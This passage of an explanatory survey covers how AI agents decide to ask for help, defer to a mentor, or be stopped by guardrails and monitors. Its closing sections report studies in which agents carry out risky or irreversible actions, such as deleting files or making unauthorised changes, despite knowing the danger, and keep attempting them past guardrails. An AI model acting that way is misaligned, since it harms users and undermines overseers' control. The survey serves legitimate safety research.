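| 7% | 7.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 9.1% | 7.0 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 |

The answer is most useful when the probability is near the break-even point of 7%. At 50% or 90%, waiting is more likely to be the right choice anyway, even though the robot is less sure what the cyclist will do at 50% and the danger is greater at 90%.

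After 20 encounters, p is 9.1% and a perfect answer would reduce the robot's expected loss by 6.4, but a real operator takes time to reply and makes mistakes. Suppose the operator has probability q of being right, regardless of what the cyclist will do. If the robot follows the operator's advice, its expected loss is (170 − 163q)/11, plus any loss from the delay. The table shows how much the robot gains by asking.

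| Operator is right | Immediate answer | Delay adds 2 | Delay adds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 5.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 4.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 60% | 0.4 | −1.6 | −3.6 |

At 57%, even an immediate answer is worth nothing, because the robot should wait whatever the operator says.

Accuracy alone can be misleading, though. An operator who always answers "will yield" is right about 91% of the time, but the answers are useless because they don't distinguish one cyclist from another.

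The robot also shouldn't ask just because it is unsure. In fog, an operator who looks through the same camera may be right only 60% of the time, and if the delay adds a loss of 2, asking is worse than waiting. Lin and colleagues describe a family of methods called "learning to defer", in which the system defers only when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed that common ways of training such a system from confidence scores can fail to learn the best rule even with unlimited data.

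### Asking when several options remain

The operator calculation requires a loss for every outcome, which is hard to supply for a household robot with thousands of possible tasks. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids this requirement with a planner called KnowNo, which asks a person whenever its prediction set contains more than one option. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

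KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, for an option not on the list.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the program reads off the probability of each letter.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold, which the engineers set by conformal prediction on 400 labelled scenarios.
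4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses from the remaining options, or stops the robot if none of them is right.

The multiple-choice format is needed because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. If a delivery robot has a threshold of 20% and gives "north gate" 55%, "east gate" 30% and "reception" 10%, it asks the customer to choose between the two gates.

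If the person always answers correctly, the robot can choose the wrong step only when the right one is missing from the set. Coverage of 85% therefore guarantees that at least 85% of plans are right. To be 99% sure of at least 85% coverage with the particular 400 scenarios they collected, the engineers have to calibrate for about 89%.

Tasks with several steps are harder to calibrate for, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues score a whole sequence by the lowest probability that the model gives to any of its correct steps, then use these scores to set a threshold. If a new sequence's score passes the threshold, every correct step in it passes too, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

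In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, but it had been told only some of them. The target success rate was 75%. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, which Ren and colleagues adjusted to give the same planning success. Each method had 50 trials.

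| Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a request | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for plans but needed help in nearly every trial. In a second experiment, with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, 87% of plans were right but the robot completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plan and that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly.

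The guarantee still holds with a weaker language model, but the planner asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the kitchen planner asked for help 86% of the time, compared with 67% with the original model. Its plans were still right 87% of the time.

KnowNo's main weakness is that its threshold doesn't depend on the losses. The threshold is the same whether the mistake would be putting a block in the wrong place on a table or putting a metal bowl in a microwave. At the crossing, a set containing only "yields" has 91% coverage, so a robot with a 90% target could go without asking, although the answer would be worth 6.4.

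Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model itself for this purpose, and reports smaller prediction sets and fewer requests for help than earlier methods. *CommCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to messages between cooperating language-model agents.

Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Deng and colleagues that picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the user's intentions, and asks it only if the gain justifies the interaction. For an instruction such as "leave it at the gate", the agent should ask which gate the customer meant. If it doesn't know when the gate closes, it should look that up, because the customer may not know either.

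An agent may also fail to use the uncertainty it has measured. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Yeke and colleagues in which robotic agents tended to go ahead despite uncertainty about what they saw or what was physically possible.

### Refusing an action that might cause harm

Asking for help works when someone can answer in time. For an agent that acts thousands of times an hour, designers may instead want a *guardrail*, a program that checks each proposed action and rejects it if the risk is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how such a program could bound the probability of harm without knowing which theory of the world is true.

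Bengio and colleagues keep the theories that remain plausible and use the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. An average over the theories could understate the risk, because the true theory may be among a minority that give harm a higher probability. Taking the highest probability from all theories, however implausible, would be safe, but the program would then reject nearly everything.

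To decide which theories are plausible, the program sorts them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. It keeps more theories when α is smaller.

Suppose the robot considers only three theories, under which 2%, 10% or 40% of cyclists fail to yield, and starts by treating them as equally likely. After one failure in 20 encounters, the theories' posterior probabilities are 50.2%, 49.7% and 0.09%. The average probability of a failure, weighted by these posteriors, is 6.0%, so a guardrail that limits the average to 7% would let the robot go.

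| α | Theories kept | Highest harm probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 2% | GO allowed |
| 1% | 2% and 10% | 10% | GO rejected |
| 0.05% | all three | 40% | GO rejected |

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory stays on the list at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. Here each prior is 1/3, so α = 1% is small enough for a 95% guarantee. The bound holds whenever the true theory is on the list, because the highest harm probability on the list is then at least as high as the true harm probability.

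The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which never rises on average as data arrive. The chance that this reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. If it never does, the posterior always stays above δ times the prior, and so above α. The true theory then always passes the test, because the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1.

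This result holds even when observations aren't independent, so it applies to an agent whose own actions affect its data. It requires a countable list of theories that includes the true one with a prior above zero. The program also has to calculate the posterior correctly, and someone has to define harm precisely enough for every theory to assign it a probability. If the true failure rate were 20%, none of the three theories at the crossing would be right, and the guarantee would not apply.

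Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations. With enough data, the program can find the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability, and use that theory's harm probability as the bound. The proof doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine had ten features that the agent could see, and each feature either added 1 to the average reward or added nothing. The agent had to work out which features raised the reward, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible theories. If a single reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the machines with the highest average rewards were also the most dangerous.

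Each game lasted up to 25 turns and ended early if the guardrail rejected every machine. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games at each setting.

- With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward.
- With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent.
- With intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average harm probability, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

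The guarantee is therefore hard to use even in a small problem. With 1,024 equally likely theories, α must be below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence. A more realistic model could have vastly more theories, so α would have to be far smaller, which would probably make the guardrail even more cautious.

A less obvious problem with a large α is that the guardrail can underestimate the risk from more dangerous machines. In a separate test, its estimate was above the true harm probability more often than the theory guarantees, but most of these overestimates were for safer machines. For machines with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

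When α is near 1, the program keeps little more than the single most probable theory, so its "highest" harm probability is only a best guess. Any large error in that guess must be an overestimate if the true harm probability is close to zero, but it could also be an underestimate if the true probability is 50%. Designers should therefore check a guardrail's estimates for dangerous actions separately, since a good overall record may come mostly from harmless ones.

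A limit on each action can also allow a large total risk. If each of the 25 actions in a game had a 10% probability of harm, the game would have a 93% chance of ending in an explosion. To keep the total below 5%, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.2%. This explains why many games ended in explosions under a 10% limit, even when the guardrail knew the true theory.

Newer guardrails are more practical. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to estimate the immediate danger of a language-model agent's next action and the risk accumulated over its earlier actions. It then lets the action pass, holds it when the evidence is weak or the accumulated risk is high, or blocks it. Lin and colleagues also describe "capability gating", which withholds whole classes of irreversible operations in advance. For example, a delivery agent might be unable to issue refunds,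 so its safety would not depend on accurately estimating the risk of each one.

### Deferring to a mentor

A guardrail that rejects every unfamiliar action also prevents the agent from learning whether those actions are safe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes a way around this problem, in which a cautious agent can hand control to a mentor, who may be a person or a program that designers already trust.

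Their agent keeps the most probable models of the world, adding them until their combined posterior probability exceeds β, then applies the worst-case rule to the expected losses under those models. With β = 95%, the robot with three theories would keep the two with failure rates of 2% and 10%. The worst expected loss for GO is then 10, so the robot waits.

To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, in proportion to their posterior probabilities. It calculates how well that mentor would do in that world, and defers if the result beats the agent's own worst-case result by more than a random margin. It also defers if its own worst-case result is as bad as possible.

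Suppose the robot considers only the current crossing. About half the time, it draws the theory with a 2% failure rate. If it also draws a mentor who would go, the mentor's expected loss is 2, which is 5 less than the loss from waiting. The robot defers if the random margin is below 5. If the real mentor then goes, the robot sees how a cyclist responds to a moving robot.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's results eventually become at least as good as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls towards zero. They also prove that for any event in a chosen class, designers can make the agent cautious enough that it will probably never cause the event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers don't have to list the bad events, which is an advantage over a guardrail that needs a definition of harm.

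The theorem applies equally to good events, so such an agent would also avoid some beneficial actions that nobody had tried. It also doesn't protect against a careless mentor. Like the harm bound, it assumes that one of the agent's models is true, and in general it requires far more computation than any real agent could do.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent has to ask for help. In its model, each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one.

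"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, any agent either keeps asking its mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If new situations have nothing in common with old ones, the mentor's earlier answers don't help. But if an ordinary algorithm could learn the mentor's behavior when mistakes are harmless, an agent can become almost as safe as its mentor while asking less and less often.

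*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) continues this work. Most learning theory requires only that the average shortfall per step shrinks over time, which allows the total to keep growing. For settings where a single mistake can be fatal, the paper's goal is instead a total shortfall that approaches zero as the planned number of steps increases.

### When stepping in would help

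Many monitoring systems for language-model agents estimate the probability that a task will fail and call for help when that probability passes a threshold. But the right decision also depends on what the help would change. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is usually easy to undo, with emailing the wrong person, which may not be.

The *intervention advantage* takes this into account. For an intervention i, such as asking, stopping or handing over, it is

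advantage of i = expected loss if the agent continues − expected loss if i happens now

The loss after the intervention includes the time and effort it takes. The agent should intervene if the advantage is positive, and if there are several possible interventions, it should choose the one with the largest advantage.

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of having picked the wrong file or recipient. Asking the user adds a loss of 3 and always produces the right answer.

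| Next action | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss if it continues | Loss if it asks | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the file | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | −2.8 |
| Send the email | 20% | 100 | 20 | 3 | 17 |

The agent should open the file without asking, but ask before it sends the email. After it sends the email, asking is useful only if the user can limit the damage, even if the agent becomes certain that the recipient was wrong.

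Chow's rule covers the special case in which an agent's only alternative to acting is to abstain at a fixed loss. The advantage of abstaining then rises with the risk, so the agent can decide correctly by abstaining whenever the risk exceeds a threshold. This threshold can fail when interventions work in some situations but not in others.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household, up to a chosen point. From there they tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. A high score showed that the agent was likely to fail, but not whether the expert could still complete the task.

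A standard correction reduced the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but it didn't improve the decisions based on that score. The correction changes the scores without changing their order, so two situations with the same score still get the same score.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on the same inputs, but had it predict the result of handing over instead of the chance of failure. Average regret, the shortfall from the best of the three options, fell from 0.51 to 0.09. The expert in these tests had perfect knowledge of the task, while in a live test on 300 new tasks it was a stronger language model.

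| Method | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure is likely | 48% | 37% |
| Controller trained on the results of interventions | 35% | 45% |

The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions. The method also works only where designers can return to the same point and try each option. They can do this in a simulator, but rarely in a live setting such as a customer's inbox.

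### The costs of asking too often

Interrupting an agent can ruin a task that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a program that predicted failures well, giving a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 94% of the time. When the program predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On one set of questions, the MiniMax-M2.1 model answered 64% correctly without interruptions and at most 38.5% with them.

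Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d

so intervening helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a trial of 50 household tasks with the Qwen-3-8B model, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed on about 89% of tasks, so the formula predicted a benefit. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best intervention raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, recommend a small trial like this before anyone switches on automatic interventions.

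Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also found in *Agents' Last Doubt* that frequent interventions could make an agent worse. Their controller chooses whether a language-model agent should ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. To train it, they copied 1,036 decision points in a simulator, tried every permitted choice at each, and recorded whether the agent completed the task, how much interaction it needed and whether it made an irreversible change without permission.

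The controller worked best when it returned control to the agent after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row. Of the five rules tested for limiting the controller's interventions, only this one still helped after adjusting for the mix of tasks. The largest improvement in the simulator's overall score was 0.0575. Asking a question did not clearly prevent serious errors. Unauthorised irreversible changes occurred in 4.3% of runs after a question and 3.7% after an immediate irreversible action, although the two groups came from different sets of decision points.

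When an agent can safely repeat a task, it may be better to check its confidence after finishing. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared agents that paused to reflect when they were uncertain with agents that finished, checked their confidence and started again if it was low. Starting again gave better accuracy for a similar number of steps, with two models on three benchmarks. If the result can't be undone, as with a sent email or a collision, the agent has to check before it acts.

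An agent cannot rely on its supervisor to step in on time. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that people took over from a robot after its progress had stalled or reversed, and that a single poor action did not explain when they stepped in. Cohen and Hutter warn that a supervisor may also fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster.

People who answer too many questions may also become slower or less careful. If an operator is right 95% of the time and the delay adds 2, each question at the crossing is worth 3.6. If the robot asks twice as often and the operator's accuracy drops to 80%, each question is worth 1.4, so two are worth less than one was before. An operator who ends up approving every request gives the robot no information about whether the cyclist will yield.

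## Tracking risk through a long task

An operator's answer at the crossing settles one decision, but a language-model agent may make dozens in a single task. To arrange a delivery, it might read the customer's messages, look up the building, check when each gate closes, book a courier and send a confirmation. The customer cares whether the whole task succeeds, and a supervisor needs a warning early enough to step in.

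Because later steps build on earlier ones, a single mistake can spread. Suppose a customer says "north gate", but the agent writes "east gate" in its notes at step 3. The agent may then look up the east gate's closing time and send a courier there, with good reason to be confident in each of those steps. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, call this a "spiral of hallucination", because the agent comes to treat its own error as a fact about its surroundings.

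Tools can also return faulty or outdated results. Suppose a web page with closing times is up to date 90% of the time, and the agent reads it correctly 99% of the time. The agent then has the right closing time only about 89% of the time. Asking the model the same question repeatedly would test only its reading of the page. Lin and colleagues point out that introspection on the model cannot estimate this outside uncertainty. The agent can sometimes reduce it by querying an unreliable service again or checking a second source, but reloading an outdated page would not help.

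### Fifty steps with a 1% chance of failure

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of failing if all earlier steps have succeeded, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

| Chance of failure per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 7.7% | below 0.1% |

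If the agent notices and fixes half of its failures, the chance of an unfixed failure falls to 0.5% per step, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises to 78%.

The forecast during the task also depends on whether the agent can detect failures. If it can confirm that the first 30 steps worked, only the remaining 20 can still fail, and its chance of success is 82%. If it can't detect failures, it learns nothing by reaching step 30, and the chance is still 60%.

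### Why step confidences do not simply multiply

Multiplying 0.99 by itself was correct because the 1% chance of failure applied to each step given that all earlier steps had succeeded. An agent's confidence in a step usually isn't conditional on earlier success. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show how much this difference matters.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong probability that all the steps succeed, even when each confidence is calibrated. Suppose a single fair coin flip determines the outcome of two steps. If both succeed on heads and both fail on tails, the chance that both succeed is 50%. If the first succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the chance is 0%. Each step succeeds half the time in either case, so 50% confidence in each is calibrated, but multiplying gives 25% in both cases.

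For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. In the coin example this is 25% + ρ × 25%, with ρ equal to 1 or −1. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 85.5%, compared with 81% if they were independent.

With more than two steps, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine the answer. The product that is always correct uses conditional probabilities:

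P(task succeeds) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds, given that step 1 did) × P(step 3 succeeds, given that steps 1 and 2 did) × …

For the coin, this gives 50% × 100% in the first version and 50% × 0% in the second.

Early mistakes tend to cause later ones, so failures at different steps are positively correlated. Multiplying the steps' success rates therefore underestimates the chance that a run has no failures, because when failures cluster in the same runs, more of the other runs are free of them. If an agent's multiplied confidences are far too high, the likelier cause is overconfidence at each step. An agent that states 99% confidence for steps that succeed 97% of the time would forecast a 60% chance of success over 50 steps, while the product of the true rates is 22%.

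Lin and colleagues found this pattern in chains of four unrelated mathematics and trivia questions. The average calibration error was 16 to 20 percentage points for single answers and 36 to 53 points for the multiplied confidences. Only one condition had a measurable correlation between errors, and in that condition overconfidence in individual steps had about ten times the effect of the correlation.

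In theory, the problem would disappear if a step counted as successful only when the task could still succeed afterwards. Step 1 in the second coin version would then always fail, and a calibrated agent would give it a 0% chance of success. But labeling a step this way requires knowing whether any successful continuation exists, which is nearly the question the agent was trying to answer.

### Testing a forecast during the task

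Instead of multiplying step confidences, the agent can state at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues propose a measure for such forecasts, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error:

1. Record the agent's forecast at each checkpoint, and later record whether the task succeeded.
2. Group the forecasts into bins, such as 60% to 70%.
3. In each bin, find the difference between the average forecast and the share of forecasts that success followed.
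4. Average these differences, ignoring their signs and giving more weight to bins with more forecasts.

A low calibration error can hide large errors at particular stages of a task. Suppose an agent starts 100 tasks and forecasts a 60% chance of success for each. Fifty tasks finish successfully before step 20. At step 20, the agent forecasts 60% again for the other 50, and 20 of them succeed. Success followed 90 of its 150 forecasts, or 60%, so the calibration error is zero. But the forecasts were 10 points too low at the start and 20 points too high at step 20. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the average forecast minus the actual success rate at different stages.

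The shorter test used 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require an agent to combine facts from several articles. The agent could search for an article or give its answer, and had at most six steps. The longer test used ALFWorld, the simulated household, with a limit of 50 steps. A positive gap in the table means the forecasts were too high.

| Model and task | Tasks completed | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
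|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 points | +83 points |

All four agents were overconfident late in the run, when a supervisor most needs a warning. Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts, but the ALFWorld figures come from hundreds of runs. Llama's 83-point gap means at most 17% of its runs still going in the last ten steps succeeded. Successful runs tend to finish early, so the agents should have lowered their forecasts as the steps ran out.

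Lin and colleagues then compared the forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number, fitted to the outcomes of other runs. "Ranking" in the table is the chance that a checkpoint from a successful run gets a higher forecast than one from a failed run, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model and task | Calibration error, agent | Calibration error, step number | Ranking, agent | Ranking, step number |
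|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 12.5 points | 4.6 points | 59% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 20.9 points | 2.1 points | 53% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 65.0 points | 0.9 points | 29% | 77% |

On ALFWorld, the step number did better than the forecasts by both measures. Llama's forecasts ranked runs worse than chance because it tended to be more confident in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, the Qwen model's forecasts differed too little from the baseline to be conclusive. Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, because its runs were so short and similar that the step number carried almost no information. A designer therefore has to test on the actual task whether an agent's stated confidence adds anything to a step counter.

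The baseline must use only what a supervisor could know during the run. On HotpotQA, the Qwen agent was right in 77% of runs that ended after three steps and 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. A baseline that used each run's final length would therefore score well, but a supervisor can't know that length until the run ends.

The baseline also had the advantage of being fitted to data, so Lin and colleagues applied a standard correction to the agents' forecasts. For the Qwen agent on HotpotQA, the correction reduced the overall calibration error to 2.8 points but barely changed its overconfidence late in the task. For Llama, it replaced nearly every forecast with about 11%, the average success rate across checkpoints. Those forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated but could not be used to tell a good run from a bad one.

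### Early errors in ALFWorld

ALFWorld includes an expert planner that can compute the remaining steps to the goal from any position. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not increase the number of steps remaining, then tested whether multiplying the success rates of individual steps predicts how often a run has no incorrect steps. For Qwen3.5-9B, the product over the first 20 steps was 49%, but 62% of runs had no incorrect step in that span. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual share was 27%. The product was too low in both cases, as expected when successes at different steps are positively correlated.

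The agents' confidence in single steps was also too low throughout these runs, while their forecasts for the whole task became too high. A supervisor who applied the same correction to both would make one of them worse.

The planner also showed that, in runs with at least one incorrect step, the first came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. At that step, Qwen's stated confidence in what it was doing averaged 86%, and Llama's averaged 84%. In about six in ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of the Qwen runs and 8% of the Llama runs went on to succeed. According to Lin and colleagues, the agents used up their remaining steps undoing the effects of their errors.

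These long runs used one simulated household and two fairly small models, while the study's only frontier model worked on short tasks. The results are a good reason to distrust similar agents' confidence late in a long task, but they don't show how large the error would be in a stronger agent.

### Questions that reduce uncertainty

Uncertainty does not only build up during a task. A customer-service agent may be unsure which of two orders to cancel, ask the customer, and then know. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, define uncertainty over a whole run in a way that includes the replies an agent receives:

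total uncertainty = uncertainty of the initial request + sum over turns of (uncertainty of the agent's action + uncertainty of the reply)

Each term takes into account what has happened so far. If uncertainty means entropy, the terms add up exactly.

The replies are hard to include because they come from people and tools whose behaviour the agent's model does not describe. Oh and colleagues compared two estimates of how surprising a simulated customer's messages were, one from the agent's model and one from the model that played the customer. The two estimates differed considerably.

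They then tested three simple measures of the agent's own uncertainty on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers with retail orders or phone problems. They averaged each measure over the run. The table shows how often each measure ranked a failed run as more uncertain than a successful one.

| Model and task | Tasks completed | Token probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
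|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 47% | 47% | 52% |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 65% | 66% | 58% |

Many of these figures are close to what guessing would produce, and only those for GPT-4.1 in telecom had a statistically significant correlation with the outcome. Kimi-K2.5 failed so few telecom tasks that its results there are hard to interpret.

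Averaging also gave misleading results over time. In telecom, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end in failed runs than in successful ones. Oh and colleagues attribute this to treating all actions alike. An agent may be unsure how to word a question about which order to cancel, but the reply makes success more likely. If it picks an order without asking, it may look more certain and be wrong.

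One proposal is to sort the agent's actions. When an agent asks a question or looks something up, and the action fits the established facts, the measure would reduce its total by the information gained from the reply. Other actions would add to the total as before. This is a prototype, and it depends on classifying actions and estimating information reliably, both of which are difficult.

High uncertainty about an action can also be harmless. If two couriers are equally good, an agent may choose each half the time without putting the delivery at risk. To distinguish harmless uncertainty from confusion, researchers need to know which turns were mistakes. Oh and colleagues found that only 4 of 44 agent benchmarks labeled every turn.

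### Keeping doubts in the agent's memory

Zhang and colleagues, who work at Salesforce, use uncertainty to change what the agent does next. Their method needs no extra training and works as follows:

1. At each step, the agent states its proposed action, its confidence and the reason for any doubt.
2. The program keeps the confidence and the reason in the agent's memory, so that later steps can take them into account.
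3. If confidence is below a threshold, the program asks the model to address the doubt and generates three alternative proposals.
4. It adds up the confidence behind each distinct action, divides by three and takes the action with the highest score.
5. If that score is still below the threshold and the agent has been using only its recent history, the program loads the full history and repeats the reflection.

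Suppose the three proposals for a delivery are "north gate" with 90% confidence, "north gate" with 60% and "east gate" with 95%. The north gate scores (0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 0.50 and the east gate scores 0.32, so the two proposals that agree outweigh the most confident one. If the threshold is 0.9, the top score of 0.50 is too low, so the program would load the full history, which might contain the customer's original message.

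Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Agent | ALFWorld tasks completed | WebShop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection not guided by confidence | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Choice among repeated samples | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Doubts kept in memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection at low confidence only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
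| Both parts of the method | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Most of the improvement came from reflection. Memory alone had little effect on the success rate, but it made the agent's confidence more realistic. It reduced the calibration error on ALFWorld from 25.5 to 10.4 points when each run's confidence was taken from its least certain step. The full method also raised the score of a research agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.6 to 52.0 on 100 research tasks, although Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results.

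Reflection often raised confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, because it sometimes led the model to accept a bad plan. A supervisor who saw only the confidence after reflection could be falsely reassured, so it would be safer to keep the confidence from before reflection too.

The method still helped overall. Zhang and colleagues report that it corrected 14.3% of the standard agent's failures and spoiled 3.6% of its successes, but these figures match the 10.7-point improvement on ALFWorld only if they are shares of all tasks. In that case, the method rescued about 39% of failing runs and ruined about 6% of successful ones. By the earlier formula for whether interruptions help, it would then benefit any agent that fails on more than about 13% of tasks.

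Stated confidence looks much better in this study than in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Even for the standard agent on ALFWorld, confidence at the last step was higher in a successful run than in a failed one 91% of the time. The two studies used different models, but timing probably also explains part of the difference. By the last step, an agent can often see whether it has put the object in the right place, but it is then too late for the supervisor to prevent a failure.

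### Knowing a risk and acting on it

An agent can also recognise that a type of action is dangerous and still take it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, give the example of a command that deletes every file on a computer. Models readily agree that it is dangerous when asked, but may run such commands during a task.

They built three tests from the same 328 simulated runs, in each of which an agent had done something risky:

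- In the knowledge test, the model read a short abstract description, such as an agent deleting files without checking whether they were important, and had to say whether it was risky.
- In the identification test, it read the full record of the run and answered the same question.
- In the execution test, it took over the run just before the risky action. It passed if another language model gave its next actions the highest safety score.

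| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| Average of all nine models | 99.3% | 78.2% | 13.3% |

Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that always answered "risky" would score 100%. The results therefore don't measure how well the models distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. The runs had also already led an agent into danger, so 13% is not a safety rate for ordinary tasks. Even so, the gap between identification and execution is large, and it did not shrink in more capable models (rank correlation of −0.06).

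Tang and colleagues made agents safer by separating acting from checking for risk. Before each check, the model rewrites the run as a short abstract description, since models recognise risks more easily in that form. A second copy of the same model then checks the proposed action. If it finds a risk, it returns a critique and the agent tries again. Averaged over eight models, the share of safe runs was 14% with no safety measures, 45% with safety instructions in the prompt, and 69% with the checker. The checker had little effect on the agents' helpfulness compared with the instructions alone. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the helpfulness score was 1.45 out of 3 with the checker and 1.52 with the instructions.

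These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones do better in some conditions. *AURA-Eval* (2026) stopped recorded runs at a dangerous point and had 20 models continue them, scoring separately whether each model noticed the risk and what it did. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases when there was a safe way to fulfil the request, and in 27–40% when there was none. Open-weight models more often carried out the request anyway and acted unsafely on 58–83% of items. A test in which the agent can always finish the job safely may therefore make it look far more careful than it is.

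Tool access itself seems to affect how safely an agent behaves. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models which followed every rule in text-only tests could take risky actions once they had tools, and that poor understanding of the rules was not the main reason. The study also counted attempts at such actions separately from harm, because an outside guardrail can prevent harm while the agent keeps trying.

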